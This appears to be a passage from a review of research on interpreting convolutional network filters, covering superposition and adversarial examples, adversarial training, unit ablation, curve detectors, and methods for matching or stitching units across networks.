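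Suppose someone alters a picture of a lamp so that the bed and dog features each rise to 0.4. The lamp readout falls from 1 to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bed and dog readouts are each 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the nonlinearity still removes them. The later layer therefore has a 40% weaker lamp response and no sign of the bed and dog features that caused it. With three units and three perpendicular directions, the same alteration wouldn't affect the lamp readout.

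In this layer, the first unit is the lamp readout. If its sign were reversed, the unit would respond to both beds and dogs, making it polysemantic. Larger layers allow many more overlaps. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that an attacker can combine many small overlaps. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 changes the target's readout by 0.5. The change to the image would look like noise, because the 100 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

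### Tracing attacks to interference

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack for a simple linear network with a narrow middle layer. To move an input from class j to class k with the smallest total change, an attacker should use

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W maps the input to the middle layer and w_j and w_k are the readout directions of the two classes. Each part of the input changes in proportion to how far its own direction points from the first class towards the second, even if it has nothing to do with either.

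A standard search found attacks on trained networks that closely matched the ones this formula predicts. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

The geometry also explained which attacks spread between networks. When features in the training data occurred independently, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the features occurred together in a strict pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks spread. This may be why attacks on image classifiers often work on several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would overlap their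 features in similar ways.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers that classify images. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Overlap therefore shaped the attacks when the classes had to share dimensions, but had little influence when they didn't. These tests cover only the output layer, where the class directions are known. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only possible cause.

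Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and counted the active features. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and adversarial images activated 351. We would expect this increase if the attack works by raising many interfering features at once. A weaker attack, which changes the image in a single step, raised the count in that group by only 2%.

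Interference might also make a unit respond when its named property is absent. If a lamp unit responds weakly to beds, it could be partly detecting beds, or the response could be a side effect of sharing, which later layers normally remove with a negative bias. This is another reason to look at weak responses separately from strong ones.

### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

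If interference makes networks fragile, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Adversarial training changes each training image in the most damaging permitted way before updating the weights. Its goal is to minimise

E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)],

the average loss under the worst small change. If this also left units with fewer overlapping features, a simple way to get filters with clear labels would be to train the network adversarially.

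Gorton and Lewis found the expected reduction in superposition in small artificial networks that store 100 features in 20 units. They could not measure superposition directly in the ResNet-18, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder. Networks with more adversarial training gave lower errors when the number of active features was the same. They reason that fewer overlapping features are easier to rebuild. However, partly random autoencoders can also rebuild a layer's responses well, and training could have made the responses simpler in some other way.

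Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. He built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design makes this outcome likely, because the attacker can completely overwrite any weak feature. The weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attacker may change the input by 10% of its average length, or about 1.3 when a fifth of the features are active. Elimadi also limited the experiment to levels of sparsity at which adversarial training was known to drop more features, so the experiment explains the reduction where it occurs but doesn't show how general the reduction is.

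Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the effect can go either way. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and computed pᵢ, the share of the total activity that belongs to feature i. From these shares they computed an effective number of features and divided it by the number of units, N:

F = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), ψ = F/N.

A layer with two units and four equally active features has F = 4 and ψ = 2. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is 2.56 and ψ is 1.28. When ψ is above 1, the features must share units.

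In small networks that classified images of digits or clothing, adversarial training roughly doubled the number of features in some two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Convolutional networks with 8 filters lost features, while those with 64 gained them, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later layers gained many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

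The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Gorton and Lewis's artificial networks had 20 units for 100 features, and their ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both tasks were hard for networks of limited capacity, and Bereska and colleagues also expect a reduction in such cases. Their results do rule out a reduction in every case, if their measure is sound. That measure also depends on autoencoders, and its absolute values change with the autoencoder's size, so only comparisons made with identical settings are meaningful.

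Adversarial training can still make filters easier to interpret, as it did for the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. But the resulting network may store more features per unit than the one it replaces, so its filters need the same checks.

### Features, noise and artefacts

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that not all invisible patterns are noise, but the useful ones may not be properties of the objects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that they could instead be artefacts, patterns that predict something but owe their form partly to the instrument.

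A lens flare is an example from photography. Its position and brightness show where the light source is, so it isn't random, but its shape and colours come largely from the lens. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we add smooth waves together to approximate a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 beside each jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no lower. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the wave.

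A convolutional network's own operations could produce such artefacts. One example is the filter steps that cause checkerboards in feature visualisations. Buckner mentions that image generators produce similar checkerboards, which can contain information about where edges lie even though the pattern is not in the scene.

Buckner proposes three ways to identify artefacts. Researchers can find out which design choices cause a given pattern. They can use triangulation, asking the same question with methods that have different weaknesses. And they can test whether knowing the pattern lets them change anything in the world. He illustrates the third with a forest where flickering sunlight gave him migraine auras. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but stopping it with medicine would not have changed the trees.

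Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is a form of triangulation. By that standard, the non-robust patterns that classifiers use look more like artefacts than the robust ones do. Buckner warns against deciding this too quickly, because people's inability to see a pattern doesn't show that it is an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A filter trained on suitable images could also detect a real property that people can't see.

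"Noise-driven" is therefore a narrower verdict than it seems. It fits a filter whose match with a label disappears on new images, or is no better than the match an untrained filter achieves. It doesn't fit a filter that reliably predicts dogs from an invisible pattern, although "dog" may be the wrong label for it. The tests in this section support more specific descriptions:

| Result | Description |
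|---|---|
| One visible cue accounts for most of the response | A feature, named after the cue, such as "fur texture" |
| The response predicts the class, but a tiny change destroys it in several networks | Probably a non-robust feature |
| A tiny change destroys the response in this network only | A weakness of this network, which may coexist with a correct label |
| The pattern predicts the class but appears only with one design or training method | A possible artefact |
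| The response predicts nothing on new images | Noise-driven |

Buckner also stresses that whether an artefact matters depends on the purpose. Suppose a unit in a medical network responds to a faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner, which is used on the sickest patients. The unit helps predict the network's answers at that hospital and explain some of its errors elsewhere, but it doesn't show what the disease looks like.

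## Removing, forcing and rebuilding filters

The tests so far show what makes a unit respond, but not whether the network uses that response. To find out, researchers change the response and measure the effect on the network's output.

### How to switch off a unit

Switching a unit off, or ablation, takes four steps:

1. Run the network on new images and record its accuracy for every class.
2. Replace the unit's feature map with values that don't depend on the image. Leave the other units alone and don't retrain the network.
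3. Run the same images again and record how far the accuracy for each class falls.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen units from the same layer.

The result of removing a filter depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a lamp unit has a response of 5 in the 10% of images that contain a lamp and 0 in the rest. If we replace its output with zero, the later layers receive what they normally receive from an image without a lamp. If we replace it with the unit's mean, they receive 0.5, a value the unit never produces. We can also use the unit's response to another image, chosen at random. That value is always realistic, but it will be 0 nine times out of ten, so the investigator has to average over many random choices. For a unit whose response always lies between 9 and 11, the mean is a safer choice than zero, which is far outside the unit's normal range.

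Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by setting their outputs either to zero or to their mean. Using zero did significantly less damage, perhaps because many units output zero most of the time anyway. They zeroed the units' outputs, not their weights. Zeroing the weights can have a different effect when batch normalisation follows the filter, because it subtracts a stored mean. If that mean is −2, a filter with all its weights at zero passes on a positive constant instead of zero.

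Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on one class. In a network with 365 classes of equal size, losing 50 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or 0.14 points. But the largest drop among many classes is almost never zero, even for a useless unit. Suppose that removing a unit changes the answers to 4 of the 200 test images in each class, and that each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. The expected net change is zero, but in about 23 of the 365 classes all four changes will be new errors, which lowers accuracy in those classes by 2 points.

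Removing any twenty units may do some harm, so random units provide the baseline. They should come from the same layers as the chosen units, because ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones in all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. In a language model, Dravid and colleagues removed the 2,672 of 36,864 units that had a matching unit in another model. They compared the damage with that from removing five random sets with the same number of units in each layer. Removing the matched units did disproportionate harm. Five sets are enough to reveal a large difference, but a permutation test at the 5% level needs at least 19 random sets.

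### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, two groups used ablation to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others, and their answers seemed to conflict. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity as

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. A unit with averages of 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

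Morcos and colleagues removed units from a small non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, may be misleading.

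However, the index used by Morcos and colleagues measures selectivity for classes, and a unit can detect a feature that many classes share. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A perfect animal detector, which responds with 1 to all six and 0 to the vehicles, has a mean response to the other nine classes (μ_rest) of 5/9 and a selectivity of only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports Ukita's finding that removing units highly selective for edge orientation hurt a convolutional network more than removing less selective ones. This fits the distinction between classes and features, and the paper counts it as evidence that some types of selectivity matter.

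In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in that layer lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points when removed, well above what random changes would produce.

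They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference, but this comparison favours the chosen units because they were selected for the damage they caused. A random rotation of the layer is a fairer baseline. Zhou and colleagues zeroed one rotated direction at a time and again recorded the damage to the worst-hit class. The damage was less concentrated than with the original units.

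Both results hold in the AlexNet. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy and the more it lowered the accuracy of the worst-hit class. Removing a selective unit may lower one class's accuracy by 50 points and leave the others unchanged, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Removing an unselective unit that lowers every class's accuracy by 0.3 points does twice as much harm overall. The two groups therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether to judge a unit's importance by its effect on overall accuracy or on individual classes.

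Zhou and colleagues also tested whether labels predict this damage. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, which of 365 classes its removal would damage most. On units from two other AlexNets, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time. This is good evidence that concept labels carry some information about what units are for, though far from enough to predict the effect of every unit.

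### Which units does a ski resort need?

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied how few units a class depends on. They used a VGG-16, a convolutional network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For a given class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on other images.

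For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Larger groups gave these results:

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
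| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units that mattered to many classes also tended to match labelled concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. This fits the idea that the network's clearest units detect parts that scenes share, such as trees, rather than whole classes.

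A large effect from ablation is not by itself evidence of meaning. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels and others on the real ones. As units were removed, accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. These memorising networks relied heavily on their units, but the units had mostly learned which arbitrary label went with which image. The ski resort result is more convincing because removing the units reduced accuracy on a class that the units' labels would lead us to expect.

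*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found similar class-specific effects in an audio model. Switching off 26 units that responded to both classical music and jazz caused more targeted damage than switching off random units, and accuracy on country and pop improved. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole units. It ranks every weight in an image classifier by size and measures how much of the accuracy depends on each part of the ranking.

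### Why a small effect can mislead

If two units do the same job, removing either one may have no effect. Suppose two units each have a response of 1 to a lamp, and the next layer detects a lamp whenever their sum is above 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the network still detects the lamp and each unit looks useless. The network misses every lamp only when both are removed, because the sum is then 0. Testing all pairs would reveal this, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and a feature may have more than two copies.

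Dropout can encourage such copies because it switches off units at random during training, so a network that keeps a feature in only one place will often lose it. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the units in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet. Removing single units from that layer then did much less damage to any class, and fewer of its units matched a concept. Single units in the layer before it became more important. If removing a unit from one layer has little effect, the reason may therefore be how the network was trained rather than that the feature is unimportant.

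One remedy is to remove a direction instead of a unit. If h is the list of all the units' responses and v is a direction of length 1, the new responses are

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

For the two lamp units, h = (1, 1) and v = (0.71, 0.71), so v · h is 1.41 and h′ is (0, 0), which removes the feature from both units at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing a direction in this way after finding that a language-model unit which separated grammatical words from content words had almost no effect when removed alone. Other features may overlap with the same direction, and removing it weakens them too. The baseline is the effect of removing random directions from the same layer.

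Another remedy considers many sets of removed units together. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) describes each set by a mask, a list with 1 for each unit kept and 0 for each unit removed, and computes how probable each mask is given that the network answers correctly. If all masks are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule makes this probability proportional to the network's accuracy under the mask. Suppose accuracy is 100% when at least one of the two lamp units is kept and 50% when both are removed. The three masks that keep a lamp unit then each get a probability of 1/3.5, or 29%, and the mask that removes both gets 14%. This lower probability shows that accuracy depends on keeping at least one lamp unit, which removing one unit at a time does not reveal.

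Another problem is that the later layers were trained with the unit present, so some of the damage from removing it may come from the unfamiliar combination of responses they now receive. Retraining can often restore overall accuracy, even after many units have been removed. Ablation without retraining is therefore evidence that this trained network relies on a unit, but not that the task requires one like it.

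Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that raises or lowers class selectivity while the network trains. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) presents this as a way around the limits of ablation. Raising selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, while lowering it made them more resistant to natural disturbances of the image. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important for learning in the first few passes through the training data. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the finished network can do without many of them.

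### Forcing units on

Ablation switches a unit off to test whether the network needs it. The opposite test forces units on and checks whether the expected feature appears. The result is easiest to interpret in an image generator, because the output is a picture. Bau and colleagues used a convolutional generator trained on photographs of churches and chose the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Switching them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed much the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had hidden them.

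They then forced 20 door units to a high value at chosen positions. Doors appeared in buildings, especially where there had been a window, in a size and style that suited the building. It was almost impossible to produce one in the sky or on a tree. The units therefore help to cause doors, but only in combination with the rest of the scene, a condition that a label such as "door" leaves out.

An investigator who changes a filter in a classifier can predict which images the network should classify less accurately. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a unit that detects animals' heads and necks facing right. Removing it caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Predicting this error is more specific than predicting a drop in accuracy for dogs, because removing a unit that detected fur would affect the classification of animals facing either way.

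### Curve detectors

The most thorough case that single filters represent a real feature concerns ten units in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Each seems to detect curves of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose these units because curves are easy to draw and the units are only a few layers from the image, which makes it practical to trace how they work.

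Cammarata and colleagues studied one unit most closely. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so "clock" was a plausible label as well as "curve". Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, drawn equally from weak and strong responses, without seeing how the unit had responded to each. Images with strong responses nearly always had a curve in the right orientation. But strong responses are rare, and the unit is active at only 11% of positions. When the team weighted each level of response by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The team then traced what had activated the unit in the remaining images and found faint curves in many of them, but this check was not blind, so it is weaker evidence than the original sorting.

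The unit's response does not depend on clocks, because it also responds strongly to drawn curves, which have no dial or hands. The team drew curves at many orientations and radii and recorded the response to each. The strongest responses were up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs. The response faded as the curve turned away from the preferred orientation, but changing the colour or filling made little difference. Angles made of two straight lines had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder. Straight edges in the right orientation also excited the unit somewhat, as expected if it responds to them as very shallow curves.

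In a further test, the team rotated photographs that excited one of the ten units. As that unit's response faded, the response of the next one rose. Ten unrelated units would be unlikely to respond in sequence like this, so the test supports the labels of the whole group.

In the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a curve detector's response by several standard deviations. The detector may therefore fail the formal test for a robust feature even though it clearly responds to curves.

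### Reading the detector from its weights

A filter's weights can show how it computes its response once we know what the incoming maps mean. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at the weights between mixed3b and the layer before, which contains simpler curve detectors. Each pair of units has a 5×5 grid of weights. For two units with the same preferred orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. A simplified grid for an arch looks like this:

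```
-0.5  -0.5  -0.5  -0.5  -0.5
-0.5   1     1     1    -0.5
 1    -0.5  -0.5  -0.5   1
 0     0     0     0     0
 0     0     0     0     0
```

If the simpler detector responds with 1 at each of the five positions along the arch, the total is 5. If the five responses instead fall in a straight line across the second row, the total is only 2. For simpler detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the other way lowers the response. Each grid also rotates with the orientation of its detector.

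This is much stronger evidence than a regular-looking grid alone, because the meaning of the incoming maps comes from separate tests. But Olah and colleagues multiplied the 5×5 convolution by the 1×1 convolution before it, which ignores a nonlinearity between them. Many smaller weights also remain unexplained, so the unit could have a rare second function.

The units that receive the curve detectors' output are also consistent with the label. In the next layer, they include detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. One unit there looked like another curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, but photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

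### Writing the filters by hand

If researchers understand how a detector works, they should be able to build one without copying it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the curve detectors. They used a small Python program to set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of units over five layers, without any training. The program followed their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves.

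The hand-written detectors responded to drawn curves roughly as the learned ones did across a range of orientations and radii. They handled colours and textures less well, so they account for the learned units' response to a curve's shape better than for their tolerance of other variation. The comparison also covered only the units' responses, not their effect on the network's answers. To measure that effect, an investigator would replace the learned units with the hand-written ones and see how much of the accuracy lost by zeroing the ten units is recovered.

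Chance or a flexible fit can't easily explain this success, because nobody searched through a list of labels or adjusted the weights to match the responses. But the result doesn't show that most filters would pass, since the team picked a promising group and spent months on it. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units well.

### The missing orientations

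The ten units' responses to drawn curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to "double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's responses into a larger set of candidate features, on the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors. When she ran the same test on its features, some closely matched the known units, and others peaked at orientations where no single unit did.

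The autoencoder split one double curve unit mainly into three features. Two responded to one curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error. When she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on total feature strength, the maximum response of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion and the view that the unit stores two features in superposition. She describes the work as a very early report based on examples.

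A feature that fills a gap might also be a simple mixture of its neighbours. Suppose two units respond most to curves at 0° and 60°, and each response follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30°. Their sum is 1.14 at either of those angles but 1.21 at 30°, so adding them produces a detector for curves halfway between the two. The network may well represent the missing curves this way, but an autoencoder could also construct the mixture even if later layers don't use it. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can remove the new direction and check whether the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer respond less to curves at that angle.

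## Mapping the filters of one network onto another

If a filter arose only because of one network's random start, a second network with a different start should not contain it. Finding the same filter in both is therefore evidence against chance, and this test needs no labelled images. The strength of the evidence depends on how the networks are compared. Searching for pairs of filters with matching responses misses much of what two networks share. Joining the networks with a trained layer can create similarities that the networks themselves don't have.

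### Matching single filters

Li and colleagues measured the agreement between filter i of one network and filter j of another by their correlation,

c(i, j) = E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢ τⱼ),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the two responses at the same position of the same image, μ and ν are their averages, σ and τ are their standard deviations, and E is the average over all images and positions. The scale of the responses cancels out, so a filter still matches a copy of itself whose responses are twice as large.

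There are several ways to turn these correlations into pairs, and they can disagree. Suppose each network has three filters:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If we match each filter in A with its most correlated filter in B, A1 and A2 are both matched with B1. If the matching must be one-to-one, the highest total correlation (1.8) comes from A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, so A1 is no longer matched with B1, its near-perfect counterpart. If we keep only pairs in which each filter is the other's best match, A1–B1 and A3–B3 remain, although the correlation of the second pair is only 0.4.

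Li and colleagues compared the first two methods. The methods mostly agreed on the best-matched filters, but for other filters the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. One possible reason is that networks divide the same work among different numbers of filters. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

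Many filters had no good partner even when partners could be shared. The table gives the share of filters whose best correlation with any filter in the same layer of the other network was no higher than 0.5:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

In the fourth layer, only about 31 of the 384 filters had a correlation above 0.5 with a filter in the other network. That threshold is low, because at a correlation of 0.5 one filter's response accounts for just a quarter of the variation in the other's. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

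A filter without a partner may still represent a real feature. If a filter in one network is an equal mixture of k uncorrelated filters with equal variance in another, its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, or 0.71 for two filters and 0.45 for five. The correlations of a filter that mixes five are therefore below the 0.5 threshold, even though those five filters together detect everything it does.

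To look for such mixtures, Li and colleagues trained a 1×1 convolution to predict each filter in one network from all the filters in the same layer of the other. They penalized the size of the weights to push most of them to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 filters was enough to predict each filter nearly as well as all 96 could. In the second layer, the average was 2.5.

The predictions for layers three to five were poor even without a penalty. This may be partly a failure of training, because a mild penalty lowered the error in all three layers, which should not happen if training without a penalty had already found the best weights. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues avoided this problem in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) by starting from the exact least-squares solution.

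In 2018, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the responses of a group of filters in one network span the same subspace as those of a group in another, meaning that each group's responses can be reproduced as weighted sums of the other's. They found less similarity between convolutional layers than most researchers had expected. One-to-one matching therefore gives good evidence for some filters, particularly in the first layer, but doesn't explain most filters in the deeper layers.

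### Rosetta neurons

Two networks might share filters because they share a design. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore compared very different models: three ResNet-50s, two transformers and three image generators. One ResNet-50 had learned from class labels, one from text and one without labels.

"Rosetta Neurons: Mining the Common Units in a Model Zoo" compared a generator with another model by generating 1,600 images and running the other model on them. It enlarged both models' feature maps to a common size and correlated every unit in one model with every unit in the other, regardless of layer. It kept a pair if each unit was among the five in its model that correlated most strongly with the other. A Rosetta neuron is a generator unit that has such a partner in every other model in the comparison.

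After grouping near-duplicates, they typically found around 50 shared concepts for a set of images. For pictures of tench, a fish people often hold up for the camera, these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. A match shows that units respond alike, but it doesn't identify the feature they respond to. One shared unit seemed to respond to hats, but images generated to activate it showed that it responded to the colour red.

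Mutual best partners need a baseline too, because the highest correlation in the table always belongs to a mutual pair, even if both networks are random. In their 2026 study of transformers, Dravid and colleagues used the untrained networks described earlier and a second baseline, which paired trained networks' responses to different inputs. Neither baseline showed the steady growth in shared units that they found as trained models became larger.

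That growth followed a power law,

R = c · Nᵅ,

where R is the number of shared units, N the total number of units, and α between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. The vision models in the study had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as a competition between features for units. In their model, a feature's importance falls off as r^(−β), where r is its rank. The network gives the most important features their own units and stores the rest in superposition, as mixtures that differ from one network to the next. The number of features with their own unit then grows as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

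The theory predicts that shared units become more selective as models grow, and the measurements are consistent with this. An AI model judged each unit's top 20 images. In larger vision models, it found a single coherent feature more often in the shared units and less often in the others. These judgements are limited evidence that the shared units have one meaning, because they relied on top images alone. The power law may not hold for convolutional filters.

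### Joining two networks

Stitching, which joins the first part of one network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver), can find agreement even when one network spreads a feature over many units. The joined network computes

F(x) = g_{>j}(T(f_{≤i}(x))).

Here f_{≤i} is the sender up to layer i, g_{>j} is the receiver after layer j, and T is the joining layer. Both networks stay frozen while T is trained. If F classifies images about as well as the complete receiver does, researchers usually conclude that layers i and j represent images similarly.

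In convolutional networks, T is normally a 1×1 convolution. At every position it computes

y = Mx + b,

where x lists the sender's responses there, M is a table of weights and b a list of constants. A map of this form is called affine. With 256 feature maps on each side, M has 65,536 entries and b has 256. If the receiver's layer were a shuffled or rotated copy of the sender's, T could undo the change exactly. Researchers hoped that such a simple layer would translate between the networks without solving the task itself.

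There are two common ways to train T. Task loss matching minimises the error of the final answer,

E[L(F(x), y)],

where y is the correct label or the receiver's own output. Direct matching ignores the answer and minimises the distance between the translated responses and those that the receiver would have produced for the same image:

E‖T(f_{≤i}(x)) − g_{≤j}(x)‖.

Direct matching needs no labels and has a least-squares solution.

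Direct matching and task loss matching can lead to very different internal states. Suppose a unit in the receiver responds with 2 to images with a lamp and 0 to others, and the later layers detect a lamp when the response is above 1. The sender's response is 1 with a lamp and 0 without. Direct matching finds T(a) = 2a, which gives the receiver's normal values, 2 and 0. Task loss matching might find T(a) = 200a − 100, which gives 100 and −100. The answers are the same, and the loss is lower because they are more confident, but the receiver never produces 100 or −100 itself.

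### The case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and, according to Csiszárik and colleagues, found that the joined networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals. In early layers this could happen even if the sender had learned a different task, which suggests that early filters are fairly general. This fits the recurring weight shapes described earlier. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks of very different designs, including a transformer and a residual network. When they used an untrained sender, accuracy fell as they moved the join deeper, which they took as a sign that the joining layer wasn't doing the learning.

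Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their random initialization. With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20 pairs trained on CIFAR-10 were almost as accurate as the complete receiver at most layers. The stitch after the first convolutional layer was the worst, and it kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider networks matched better. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others.

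These results are evidence that the layers share information, but not that their filters match one to one. When Csiszárik and colleagues forced 80% to 90% of the weights in M to zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply. Task loss matching did better, but it too benefited from denser connections. The translation between two layers usually mixes many filters, so a successful stitch doesn't by itself show that, for example, filter 20 in one layer corresponds to filter 57 in the other.

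Csiszárik and colleagues also found early evidence that a stitched network can stay accurate even when its responses become less similar to the originals. They stitched a network to itself, starting with a joining layer that changed nothing, then trained that layer to make the responses less similar while keeping accuracy high. They measured similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between images in one set of responses with those in the other. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed.

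### Is a layer most similar to itself?

Balogh and Jelasity applied a test that any measure of similarity should pass. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and stitched each of a network's eight blocks to every block in the same network. Each block should be most similar to itself. They then compared different networks, where the best match should be the block in the same position. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

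| | Same block, one network | Corresponding block, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 35.28% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 66.39% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 92.50% |
| CKA | 100% | 96.11% |

In more than a third of cases, task loss matching gave a block a higher similarity to some other block than to itself. Training the joining layers must have caused this, because Balogh and Jelasity started each one from the direct solution, which did not have this problem. Task loss matching also gave high similarity to blocks at opposite ends of the network, even though early blocks tend to be general and late ones sort images into classes.

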